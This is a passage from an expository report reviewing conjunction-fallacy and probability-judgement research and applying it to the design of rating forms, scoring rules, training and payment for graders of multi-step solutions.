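Tversky and Kahneman also tested a version of the Mr. F. problem in which the second option was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55. Each part was as likely as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% among 90 students. This suggests that people judge the combination partly by how strongly its parts are connected. The extra question may help by making them think about one part separately.

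Tversky and Kahneman think that having to estimate the size of both groups prompts people to consider how the groups overlap. A student who has to say how many men are over 55 may picture a large group, most of whom have never had a heart attack.

The answer about age also sets an upper limit on the combination, but this limit would often be too high to prevent the error. Suppose a student estimates that 18% of the men have had heart attacks and 35% are over 55. She could answer 30% for the combination, which is below 35% but still an error because it is above 18%. Answering the question about age could prevent this only indirectly, if it led her to notice that her estimate for heart attacks is also an upper limit.

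A student who sees both components might instead multiply 18% by 35% and get about 6%. This is probably too low, because older men have more heart attacks. But the product of two probabilities can never exceed either of them, so anyone who multiplies will obey the conjunction rule, whether or not they understand why it holds.

The extra question might also prevent a misreading. Some students may have taken the second question to ask what percentage of men over 55 have had a heart attack, which is a conditional probability (the chance of one thing given another). To check, Tversky and Kahneman put that question to 55 other students, whose average answer was 59%. Students who had made the error in the original problem gave the combination a significantly lower average of 45%. So they had not all answered the conditional question, but some may have, since an average of 45% could be a mixture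 of high and low answers.

The published error rates cannot distinguish between these explanations. The extra question reduced errors by about the same proportion when students gave counts, which are more awkward to multiply. This is weak evidence that calculation was not the only cause. Researchers could test this better by recording all three answers from each student and checking how often the third was the product of the other two. They could also tell some students the percentage of men over 55 instead of asking for it, and ask others an irrelevant extra question, such as how many of the men are left-handed. If the irrelevant question helped as much as the original one, the benefit would have come from slowing people down.

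A grader could easily misread a question about two steps in the same way. Suppose she thinks step 1 is right in 60 of 100 solutions, and step 2 is right in 90% of those 60. Both steps are then right in 54 solutions. If she writes 90, she has probably reported how well step 2 follows from step 1. A separate question about step 2 would let her give that opinion there.

### Why both components do not help with Linda

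Most people who judged Linda had read both components before they reached the conjunction. In Tversky and Kahneman's list, "active in the feminist movement" came third, "bank teller" sixth and the conjunction last. Bill's two components also came before the conjunction. Most students still made the conjunction error.

In Neace and colleagues' study, 68% of students made the conjunction error when they gave a probability for each claim without a reference class, so asking for numbers was not enough to prevent it. The effect of the extra question in the health survey therefore seems to depend on something else in the problem.

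The 11% error rate in the health survey may be low partly because, as Tversky and Kahneman suggest, the survey asks about classes of men rather than the properties of one person. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found similar rates, 13% to 20%, when they asked about numbers of women, which would fit this explanation. But their participants gave counts and also judged both components, so the low rates may not be due to counts alone.

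A rating form that asks for a verdict on each step and then asks "how likely is it that the whole solution is right?" could therefore leave most of the conjunction error in place. The form closest to the version that worked would ask raters how many solutions in a single group have each component right, and how many have all of them right.

### The order of the questions

The 11% error rate in the health survey does not show an effect of order, because that group differed from the group with 25% errors in being asked an extra question. They estimated the number of men over 55 before they estimated the combination. Tversky and Kahneman describe no version in which students judged the combination before its components. They did find that reversing the order of the constituents made no significant difference, but this most naturally means naming age or heart attacks first within the combination.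 The health survey therefore gives no reason to put the detailed claim first on a screen, as in the layout for x + 9/x, and only the order with components first has some evidence to support it.

The order of the questions may matter because of anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number that a person already has in mind. A grader who has just given 95 to an easy step may then give too high a number to the combination. In the health survey, however, students first gave a low average of 18% for heart attacks and then an average of 30% for the combination, so any anchoring on the first answer was too weak to prevent the error.

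Two studies found that the order of questions had little effect on judgements, though neither measured conjunction errors. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, had 115 people each judge 16 probabilities in one of two orders and found no systematic difference between the orders. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students estimated how long their own projects would take, and gave ranges that were much too narrow whatever the order of the questions. A trial could cheaply settle whether order matters for graders by giving half of them the components first and the other half the combination first.

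### Required parts and alternative ways

The components of a conjunction are required parts, because all of them must be true for the conjunction to be true. Someone can also split an event into alternative ways in which it could happen, and any one of these is enough. The two kinds of splitting have different effects on judgement, although both can apply to the same solution:

| | Required parts | Alternative ways |
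|---|---|---|
| Example | A solution is right if step 1 is right and step 2 is right | A solution is wrong if step 1 is wrong or step 2 is wrong |
| What probability theory demands | The whole is at most as probable as any part | The whole is at least as probable as any one way |
| What asking about them tended to do | Reduce conjunction errors in the health survey | Raise the judged probability of the whole |

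The evidence on alternative ways comes from research on support theory, which Tversky and Koehler introduced in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

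s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Koehler and colleagues use the example of homicide, which is committed by either an acquaintance or a stranger. The theory assumes that "homicide" has at most as much support as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", and that this longer description has at most as much support as the two possibilities have in total when people judge them separately. Suppose "homicide" has a support of 4 and all other causes of death have 6. The judged probability of homicide is then 4/10, or 40%. If naming the two kinds of homicide raises the support to 5, the probability becomes 5/11, or about 45%, although the event has not changed.

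Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of them judged the probability of two diagnoses and of "none of the above". The other half were given three more diagnoses to judge as well. The first group gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%, while the second group's probabilities for the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" added up to 69%. The average for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

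The physicians with the short list may have forgotten some diagnoses, but forgetting cannot explain the results of a second experiment. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live between one and ten years, or live more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, yet the average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, a total of 164%. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about relative to those not mentioned.

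One group of medical students judged the probability that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and another group judged the probability that the same patient would die there. Their average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so people do not simply overrate whatever they have to judge. The totals went wrong only when the alternative to the named outcome combined several possibilities.

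"This solution is wrong" also covers many possibilities. A grader sees one connected argument for the solution, but few of the many ways it could fail appear on the page. Tversky and Kahneman similarly argue that imagining how a plan will unfold favours success, which follows from a series of likely steps, over failure, which can come about in many unlikely ways. Under support theory, listing possible faults, such as a division by zero or a missing case, should therefore make graders less confident that every step is right. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors spell out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis to reduce overconfidence in the same way.

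Such a list would not necessarily make graders more accurate. It would lower their confidence in sound solutions as well as faulty ones, and its effect would depend on which faults it named. Wisniewski and co-authors found that naming an atypical example of an event lowered the event's judged probability, contrary to support theory. A list of far-fetched faults might therefore make a solution seem more likely to be correct. According to the abstract of *Support Theory*, the tendency for totals to exceed 100% is less pronounced when people judge frequencies, so asking graders for counts may weaken the list's effect too.

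A related difficulty arises when graders judge rival answers to one problem separately. Koehler and colleagues told people that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences, and asked for the probability of each subject separately. The four probabilities added up to more than 100% for 108 of the 115 participants, and the total was larger when the evidence fitted all four subjects well, as when the student had taken a statistics course. If graders see four rival answers on separate screens, each with a persuasive argument, their probabilities could also add up to far more than 100%. This is not a conjunction error, and asking about the components of each answer would not reveal it.

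### Whether separate estimates are more accurate

Someone can obey the conjunction rule and still be badly wrong. For example, a student might think that 2% of men have had heart attacks and that 1% are over 55 and have had one. These estimates are consistent but may be far from the truth. Researchers who study decomposition, which means estimating parts and then combining them, examine whether the final estimate comes closer to the truth than a direct one.

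MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected it to help mainly with very large quantities that people know little about. They gave 280 people ten problems, to answer either directly or by estimating parts that a formula then combined. They measured accuracy by an error ratio, which is how many times too large or too small an estimate is. A perfect estimate has a ratio of 1. Five of the results show how much the effect varied:

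| Quantity to estimate | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Yearly immigrants to the US from Argentina | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Decomposition improved the average estimate for five of the six very large quantities and worsened it for three of the four small ones. The changes for *TV Guide* and bank failures could be due to chance, but the change for immigrants is too large to be. People's estimates of the parts of the immigrants problem varied as widely as their direct estimates of the whole, so the parts were no easier to judge.

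MacGregor and Armstrong also warn about errors in the same direction. If someone overestimates each of two parts by 20%, the product is 44% too high. MacGregor's later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats this warning for estimates made by multiplying. The warning also applies to graded steps, because a grader who has misunderstood the problem, or who tends to be generous, will probably be too confident about several steps at once.

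The probability that a solution is right is seldom an extreme number, so the large gains for car accidents are a poor guide to grading. *Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found no significant gain from splitting quantities into parts when people estimated figures from almanacs and gave ranges for them, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and estimates made from parts tended to be too high.

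The closest test for conjunctions is by Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including combinations of events. They then calculated a second forecast for each combination from the person's probabilities for single events and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, meaning they matched the actual rate of events no more closely. They were also no better at separating the events that happened from those that did not.

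*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* reports more favourable evidence. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving a set of conditional probabilities that a formula then combined. The combined answers were more accurate, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. The paper's explanation is that combining several judgements by formula reduces random error. This could also help graders who are inconsistent from day to day, but it would not correct a bias that affects all of their answers.

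*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post about forecasting, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few studies that compared decomposition with direct judgement. They add that decomposition can reduce accuracy because the parts may be less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, and because answering many questions is tiring. A commenter on the post points out that splitting a question makes people think about it for longer, which could explain some of the gains. A fair comparison would therefore give people who answer directly as much time as those who answer in parts.

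These conditions favour splitting out only some parts of a solution. It is usually easier to judge whether an equation matches the text of a problem than whether the whole solution is right. Judging an unfamiliar lemma may be just as hard as the original question, in which case asking for a separate number adds work without adding information. For a twelve-step solution, a form could let the grader mark the steps she doubts, ask for a number for each of those, and then ask in how many solutions all of them are right.

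## Combining component judgements into one score

A form that collects a number for each doubtful step still needs a way to combine the numbers into a judgement of the whole solution. People often combine even accurate numbers badly, and a formula can too if it doesn't suit the question the graders answered. Probability theory gives an exact answer for some kinds of step estimate and only a range for others.

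### The chain rule and the limits

The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Repeating this for each further step gives the chain rule:

P(all n steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step n right, given that all earlier steps are right).

The rule holds however closely the steps are connected. Multiplying probabilities that were each estimated without considering whether the other steps are right is safe only if the steps are independent. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of a paediatrician who multiplied such probabilities to find the chance of two crib deaths in one family. Children in one family share genes and a home, so one death may make another more likely.

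Separate probabilities only set limits on the whole. By the conjunction rule, the whole is at most as probable as the least certain step. The lower limit comes from counting faults. A flawed solution has at least one wrong step, so the probability of a flaw is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step is wrong. The sum may be too large, because it counts a solution with two wrong steps twice, but it cannot be too small. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that each step is right, then

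P(all n steps right) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1).

For long solutions this limit is often useless. With ten steps at 0.90 each it is zero.

### A solution with five steps

Suppose a grader gives the five steps of a solution 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90. If each number is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, then by the chain rule the probability that the whole solution is right is their product, about 0.59.

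If the step scores are separate probabilities, the probability that the whole solution is correct lies between 0.50 and 0.85. In 100 such solutions, the five steps would be wrong 5, 10, 10, 15 and 10 times. That would leave 50 solutions flawed if none had more than one wrong step, but only 15 if all the mistakes fell in the same 15 solutions. A system that misreads a problem will probably get several steps wrong at once, which moves the combined probability towards 0.85.

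Suppose the grader also gives the whole solution a holistic rating of 0.80. This is lower than each of her five step ratings, so comparing the whole with each step reveals no conjunction error. If her step ratings are separate probabilities, 0.80 is possible. If they are conditional, it is 21 points too high. The first three would then multiply to 0.77, the probability that steps 1 to 3 are all right, and the whole solution cannot be more probable than that. A form could catch this mistake by showing the running product after each step.

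The form therefore has to make clear whether each answer should be a separate or a conditional probability. For example, the answer to "In how many of the 100 solutions is step 4 right?" gives a separate probability, and the answer to "Of the solutions in which steps 1 to 3 are right, in what percentage is step 4 right too?" gives a conditional one.

The grader may also have meant 0.80 as the chance that the final answer is right, which has to include flawed arguments that reach the right answer:

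P(right answer) = P(all steps right) + P(some step wrong) × P(right answer, given some step wrong).

If 30% of flawed arguments reach the right answer, the probability of a right answer is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.3, or about 0.71. For 0.80 to be correct, about half of the flawed arguments would have to reach the right answer.

### Four scoring rules

Software can combine the five numbers in several ways. The table treats them as conditional probabilities.

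| Rule | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.59 | Each number is conditional on the earlier steps, or the steps are independent |
| Minimum | 0.85 | Other steps go wrong only in solutions where the weakest step is wrong too |
| Average | 0.90 | A good step makes up for a bad one |
| First error | 0.76 | The steps have an order, and nothing after the first mistake counts |

Under the "first error" rule, the score is the share of steps that come before the first wrong one. With these numbers, a solution would average 3.8 sound steps out of five before the first mistake, which gives a score of 0.76. This score measures how far a reader can trust the solution, not the chance that the whole solution is right.

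The average can't be read as the probability of a fully correct solution either, because at 0.90 it exceeds the 0.85 for step 4. Software that reported it that way would make a conjunction error whenever the steps differ. Padding also raises the average. Adding five trivial steps at 1.00 would bring it to 0.95 without changing the product or the minimum. The minimum ignores how many steps are doubtful, so ten steps at 0.85 get the same score as one.

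The rules also differ when graders only mark steps as right or wrong. If only the third of five steps is wrong, the product and the minimum are both 0, the average is 0.8 and the "first error" score is 0.4. If graders stop at the first error, they don't have to decide whether a step is "right" when it follows correctly from a wrong one, but a solution gets no credit for noticing and correcting its own mistake.

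### Good estimates, badly combined

When people combine probabilities in their heads, the result is usually too high. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) showed this in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, using an experiment where the right answers are known. Students at the University of Basel watched marbles being drawn from several boxes and learned how common each kind was. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind from one box, and of drawing given kinds from two boxes. The draws were independent, so the correct answer for two boxes was the product of the chances for each box.

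In the first experiment, the students' estimates for single boxes were only 0.03 or 0.04 too high on average, but their estimates for two boxes were 0.18 too high. They ranked the combinations more accurately after seeing twice as many marbles, but their estimates were still 0.17 too high, so knowing more about the components had not taught them how to combine their estimates for them.

In a second experiment with 41 students, some could see their own single-box estimates on the screen while they judged the combinations. Their estimates were 0.08 too high on average, compared with 0.20 for students who had to remember. They made conjunction errors in 41% of judgements instead of 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The display may not explain all of the advantage, because this group was already better at judging single boxes in the first round, before the display could have helped.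 By the last round, eight of the 20 students with the display made errors in fewer than 10% of their judgements, but six still made them in more than 90%.

A form can also ask for the component estimates first, so that people can use them when they judge the conjunction. Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues (2003), in *The conjunction effect*, asked 211 students to rate statements about a dull man called Ralph, including the conjunction that he was a building inspector who played in a heavy-metal band. When the conjunction came first in the list, 57% of the students made the error, compared with 31% when it came last. This is better evidence for asking about components first than the health survey, because only the position of the conjunction changed.

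Telling people the rule for combining probabilities is less reliable. In another experiment, Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues gave some students a hint that the chance of having both brown hair and brown shoes is the product of the two separate chances. These students made errors in 53% of their answers, compared with 46% for students without the hint. Feedback and $3 for each correct answer made no significant difference either, though each group had only about 12 students.

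### Why the results look like averages

Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, proposed that people take a weighted average of the component probabilities. If A is the less likely component, the estimate is

P(A and B) = β × P(A) + (1 − β) × P(B),

where the weight β is between 0.5 and 1, so the lower number counts for at least as much as the higher one. The 2013 study used a weight of 0.80. For components of 0.50 and 0.80, this gives 0.56, while the correct product for independent events is 0.40. The estimate is above the lower component whenever the two differ, so the formula predicts conjunction errors. It also implies that adding a likely component raises the estimate. A grader who combined steps like this would become more confident in a doubtful solution after reading an easy, correct step.

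When the Basel students had to remember their estimates, the formula gave a better prediction than multiplication for 18 of 21 students. When the estimates were on the screen, it did so for only 10 of 20, which suggests that more people multiply when they can see the numbers.

Averaging would also explain why people make the error even without a stereotype. Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues told students that there was an 80% chance that Bill was an accountant and a 20% chance that he played jazz, then asked for the chance of both. Any answer above 20% was an error. Among students who also read a description of Bill as unimaginative and lifeless, 62% made the error, compared with 45% of those who saw only the two numbers. Representativeness may have raised the error rate, but it can't be the whole explanation.

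In a larger experiment, 450 students answered the same question and another that added a 10% chance that Bill surfed. Their average answers were 36.25% for two components and 23.75% for three. A plain average would give 50% and about 37%, while multiplying would give 16% and 1.6% if the hobbies and the job were unrelated. For two components, a weighted average that gives the less likely component a weight of 0.80 comes fairly close, at 32%. But 45% of the students did not make the conjunction error with two components, so the mean probably mixes people who combined the probabilities in different ways. The lower answer for three components is consistent with averaging, but also with students partly understanding that each extra condition makes the whole less likely.

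Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen (1991) separated resemblance from combination in another way. They asked about conjunctions such as "Linda is active in the feminist movement and Bill plays jazz", which nobody can judge by comparing one person with a stereotype. People made the conjunction error as often as they did when both claims were about the same person. How often they made it depended on how likely each component seemed. A grader could therefore make conjunction errors even when two steps are unrelated.

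### Random noise as a rival explanation

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, think that people do follow probability theory, but with random mistakes. In their model, someone estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting those that fit, and misclassifies each case with a small probability d. If P is the true probability, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d) × P + d.

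Mistakes in deciding whether a case fits an event pull probability estimates towards 0.5. Costello and Watts assume that this decision is harder for a conjunction, so the chance of a mistake is slightly larger. The values that best fitted one set of experiments were 0.05 for a component and 0.09 for a conjunction. With these values, a component with a true probability of 0.20 gets an average estimate of 0.23, while a conjunction with a true probability of 0.19 gets about 0.25. The conjunction gets the higher estimate even though nobody has averaged the probabilities of its components.

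Costello and Watts object that averaging predicts too many errors. A weighted average always exceeds the lower component, so even with random variation people should make the error at least half the time. But Fisk and Pidgeon (1996) found rates as low as 7% for some pairs of unlikely claims. Costello and Watts's noise model reproduced the pattern in these results, with the most errors when one component was likely and the other unlikely. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they chose the true probability of each conjunction that best fit its error rate. The model also produced too few conjunctions rated above both components, 1.5% compared with 9.1% in the experiment.

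The marble experiments are evidence against noise as the main cause of conjunction errors. If random variation produced the errors, people whose answers varied more should have made more of them, but Nilsson and colleagues found almost no correlation between variability and error rate. The six students who made errors in over 90% of their judgements were the most consistent.

The two accounts make different predictions for a solution that is probably right. Under the noise model, the average estimate for a solution with a true probability of 0.59 must lie between 0.50 and 0.59, however noisy the grader is. Any form of averaging over the five steps in the example would give between 0.85 and 0.95. A holistic rating of 0.80 fits neither range. But a single rating is weak evidence, since a grader may vary from day to day or partly correct for the number of steps. Collecting many such ratings,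 with conditional estimates for every step, would show which account describes graders better.

### When adding can beat multiplying

Averaging may be a reasonable habit when people know the components only roughly, as Juslin, Nilsson and Winman argued in 2009. In *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) summarise the 2009 argument that adding weighted inputs is often as accurate as following probability theory if the inputs are noisy, for instance because they come from small samples. Sundh and Denrell go further in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*. They report that the weighted average of two roughly known probabilities correlates better with the true joint probability than their product does.

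If a grader mistakenly gives step 2 of the example 0.50 instead of 0.90, the product falls from 0.59 to 0.33, while the plain average falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. A single grading error can therefore make a good solution score lower than a bad one under the product, while averaging limits the error's effect.

A high correlation only means that the scores put cases in roughly the right order, and the scores can still be too high or too low. In the first marble experiment, students who seemed to average ranked the combinations as well as those who seemed to multiply, but their estimates were systematically too high. A project that only needs to choose the best of several solutions could therefore consider a weighted average, but one that needs the probability that a solution is right would have to correct the average first. The argument also concerns only two components and a formula that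 gives most of the weight to the lower one. It doesn't justify a plain average over twenty steps, where one fatal mistake would barely change the score.

Juslin and colleagues also tested whether people combine probabilities better when they only have to add. They used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so log probabilities of −0.07 and −0.50 combine to −0.57. Thirty students judged the chance that a patient had two unrelated viruses, given the chance of each. Before the students were taught the right calculation, the error rate was 18% with ordinary probabilities and 25% with logarithms, so logarithms alone did not help. After instruction, the rates were 6.7% and 1.4%. The arithmetic therefore seems to be part of the difficulty, though graders have little reason to learn logarithms when software can multiply.

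### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying can also give a result that is much too low. In an August 2015 article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Six stages at 50% each would give slightly less than 2%. Trump won the nomination. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, used the article as an example of the mistake of listing many stages that an outcome has to pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them into a small number.

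His main criticism, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people multiply separate probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. Someone estimating Trump's chance of surviving a late stage has to assume that he survived all the earlier ones, and a candidate who has done that is stronger than he seemed at the start. Similarly, a system that has handled the first three steps of a proof correctly has probably understood the problem, so step 4 should be given a higher probability of being correct than it would get on its own.

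People may also hesitate to give any stage a high enough number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance by late March. That required about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, figures that might have sounded overconfident. The problem grows with the number of steps. A grader who never gives a step more than 0.95 cannot give a twenty-step solution more than 0.36, even if she sees nothing wrong with it. To reach 0.90, she would need to average about 0.995 per step. A form for long solutions should therefore accept numbers very close to 1.

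Some stages may not be necessary. If the answer does not depend on a side calculation, multiplying by the probability that the calculation is correct makes the estimated probability of a right answer too low.

The chain rule still holds, and the product is exact, however small, if every stage is necessary and the conditional probabilities are correct. A critic who calls an argument a multiple-stage fallacy therefore needs to identify a probability that is too low or a stage that is unnecessary. Trump's victory does not prove that Silver's estimate was too low, since unlikely events sometimes happen, and market prices in March reflected the results of many primaries that Silver could not have known in August. Listing many alternative ways for something to happen can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high.

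*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with 75% confidence, that multiplying conditional probabilities gives systematically low answers in practice. This can happen when the same uncertainty affects every stage. Suppose one grader gives each of five steps 0.90, another gives each 0.50, and the team has no idea which is right. Averaging their numbers first gives 0.70 per step and a product of 0.17. Multiplying each grader's own numbers first gives 0.59 and 0.03, which average 0.31. If one grader is right about every step, 0.31 is the correct figure, because either all five steps have a 0.90 chance of being right or all five have a 0.50 chance. If both graders are making random errors around a true value of 0.70, the correct figure is 0.17. A team that pools several graders should therefore keep each person's step estimates, so that it can compare both calculations with how often the solutions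 turn out to be right.

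## Training, paying and pairing raters

A team can also keep the same rating form and teach raters about probability, pay them for right answers, or let them discuss their ratings with each other. All three have reduced conjunction errors in some experiments, but teaching and payment do little for people who don't notice that one claim contains the other.

### What a statistics course changes

Tversky and Kahneman gave their problems to people with different amounts of training. The table shows how many made the error.

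| Training in statistics | Ranking eight statements about Bill or Linda | Rating only the two claims about Linda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89–92% | 82% |
| One or more courses | 86–90% | – |
| Several courses | – | 36% |
| Advanced courses in probability and decision theory | 83–85% | – |

The students who rated only two claims came from different universities, so training may not explain the whole gap between 82% and 36%. But not knowing the rule can't have been the main problem for the doctoral students in the last row.

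To use the conjunction rule, someone has to notice that one claim includes the other and accept that this settles which is more probable. When there were only two claims, untrained students generally noticed the inclusion but did not accept that it settled the question, while trained students did both. A statistics course therefore seems to help people who have already noticed how the claims are related, which they are less likely to do in a long list.

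Training helps even less when a grader sees only one claim. Tversky and Kahneman point out that even an expert would find it very hard to be sure that no narrower claim would have seemed more probable to her than the one she was judging. A grader who writes 70 for "the answer is right" cannot easily tell whether she would have written 80 for "the answer is right and every step is right" if she had rated that claim instead. A team that trains its graders still needs to show them both claims.

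### Short lessons and how long they last

More recent experiments have tested much shorter lessons against a control group. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) used problems like the Linda problem. In one, Jake is 20, grew up poor, is quite violent and has been in prison. Participants decide whether it is more likely that he plays the violin, or that he plays the violin and is jobless.

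Participants answered each problem twice, first quickly under conditions that made it hard to think, then with as much time as they liked. After the lesson, most of them got the quick answer right, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is encouraging for rating work, where people often have to be quick. However, in problems like Jake's the shorter statement is always the right choice, so some participants may have learned only to pick the shorter statement, which would not help a grader who has to give a number.

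In their parallel lesson on another error, neglect of base rates, Boissin and colleagues had participants try three problems and read a short explanation after each. Each explanation gave the right answer, the usual wrong answer and the reason people choose the wrong one. The explanations contained no equations. They also didn't tell participants whether their own answers had been wrong, because the researchers didn't want them to feel judged.

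Two other studies found lasting effects. Makay, in *Cognitive debiasing in college environment*, reduced conjunction errors with a single 40-minute class, and the improvement was still significant eight weeks later. *Debiasing Decisions* compared instructional videos with computer games that gave players practice and personal feedback. One of its two experiments covered representativeness, along with two other biases. Across both experiments, the games reduced bias by about 32% immediately and 24% at least two months later, while the videos reduced it by about 19% both times. These figures combine several biases, so they do not show how much either method reduces conjunction errors.

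According to *Boosting debiasing*, a sizeable group of people remain biased after a single lesson. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Adieu Bias* that most of the research has tested English speakers on problems written for them, so a team with graders in several countries should check that the lesson works in each language.

### A practice block for graders

A practice block could begin with ten short solutions that experts have already checked. Some should reach the right answer through a wrong step, because these are the cases that a grader overlooks when she makes a conjunction error. She reads the ten and estimates how many have the right answer, and how many have the right answer and no wrong step. She then sees the true numbers, say seven and four, and the three solutions that have the right answer but a wrong step. If her second estimate was higher than her first, she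 also sees a one-sentence explanation of why that is impossible. She could then try again with two or three more sets of solutions. The session could also include the set-diagram training that Agnoli and Krantz developed.

Whether to tell graders about their own mistakes is an open question. Boissin and colleagues got good results without doing so, but in *Debiasing Decisions*, games that gave personal feedback worked better than videos. Graders are used to having their work checked, so they may mind being corrected less than volunteers in an experiment would.

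If the block takes 40 minutes, 50 graders will need about 33 hours of paid time, plus the experts' time. The follow-ups give little reason to rely on the training for much longer than two months without a refresher. Graders may also learn only to keep the second number below the first. Their answers would then satisfy the conjunction rule without being any closer to the truth, so the team should also compare their estimates with the experts' numbers.

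### Betting on Linda and on a die

When Tversky and Kahneman turned the Linda problem into a bet, the error rate was 56%, compared with 85% for the ordinary question. They suggest that the bet helped some students notice that if Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, only the bet on "bank teller" wins. The $10 prize was imaginary, though, because no one could find out what Linda does.

In the die game, 65% of students who played for a real $25 made the error, a rate no lower than among those who only imagined playing. This may be because the mistake cost them only $1.10 on average. In 20 rolls, the shorter sequence appears about 12.5% of the time and the longer one about 8.1%, so the bets were worth about $3.12 and $2.02.

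A larger prize might not have helped much either. It could have made the students try harder, but they would also have had to notice that one sequence contained the other, and in informal interviews only a few seemed to have done so. The longer sequence also looked right. Of another 50 people, 88% ranked it as the most representative of the die.

Later experiments with bets took more care to prevent misreadings. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, by Sides, Osherson and colleagues, used claims that were clearly conjunctions and found the error as often with bets as with questions about probability. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, in *A different conjunction fallacy* (2004), discouraged people from reading the plain claim as excluding the added detail and also found frequent errors. They concluded that most people do not spontaneously use the logic of conjunction when they judge chances.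 These results make it doubtful that betting itself caused the lower error rate in the Linda problem.

### Paying for the right answer

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, tested how payment and discussion affected the two-way choice about Linda. Their participants were 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, none of them psychology majors. Some received $2 whatever they answered. Others were told that there was a correct answer and that they would receive $4 for choosing it. Students worked alone, in pairs or in threes. Those in groups could talk quietly before answering, but each answered individually and did not have to agree.

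| | $2 for any answer | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50 of 86 wrong (58%) | 31 of 94 wrong (33%) |
| In pairs | 27 of 56 wrong (48%) | 5 of 38 wrong (13%) |
| In threes | 10 of 39 wrong (26%) | 5 of 48 wrong (10%) |

Students who could earn the bonus made fewer errors in every row, but the money may not have been the reason, because only those students learned that a correct answer existed. One of Tversky and Kahneman's students thought they only wanted her opinion, and a sentence saying that there was a correct answer would have removed that impression without any payment. Payment had no significant effect in Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment was much smaller.

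The effect of the bonus also depended on the wording of Linda's description. When Charness and colleagues removed the word "single" in further sessions, 36% of unpaid students working alone made the error, compared with 28% of those who could earn the bonus. The difference was about eight points, down from 25 with the original description.

A rating team could therefore start by telling graders that experts will check some of their answers, which costs little more than the checking. If it also pays a bonus, the formula should reward honest numbers. One suitable formula, based on the Brier score, pays

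1 − (p − x)²

dollars for each claim, where p is the grader's probability and x is 1 if the experts find the claim true and 0 if they find it false. On average, a grader earns most by giving the probability she really believes.

The formula also makes every conjunction error cost money. Suppose a grader gives 0.70 to "the answer is right" and 0.80 to "the answer is right and every step is right". She would have earned more by giving 0.75 to both, whatever the experts find:

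| What the experts find | Pay for 0.70 and 0.80 | Pay for 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no wrong step | $1.870 | $1.875 |
| Right answer, at least one wrong step | $1.270 | $1.375 |
| Wrong answer | $0.870 | $0.875 |

In two of the three cases she loses only half a cent, too little for her to notice. As in the die game, the payment gives her a reason to be consistent but does not show her that she is being inconsistent.

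Most of the cost comes from checking. If one solution in 20 is a checked item and an expert needs half an hour for each, 1,000 graded solutions will take 25 hours of expert time. The checked items have to look like all the others, or graders will save their effort for the checked ones. Paying graders for agreeing with each other would be cheaper, but it could make the grading worse, because a grader who gets the answer right will lose money when most of the others make the same mistake.

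### What people learn from each other

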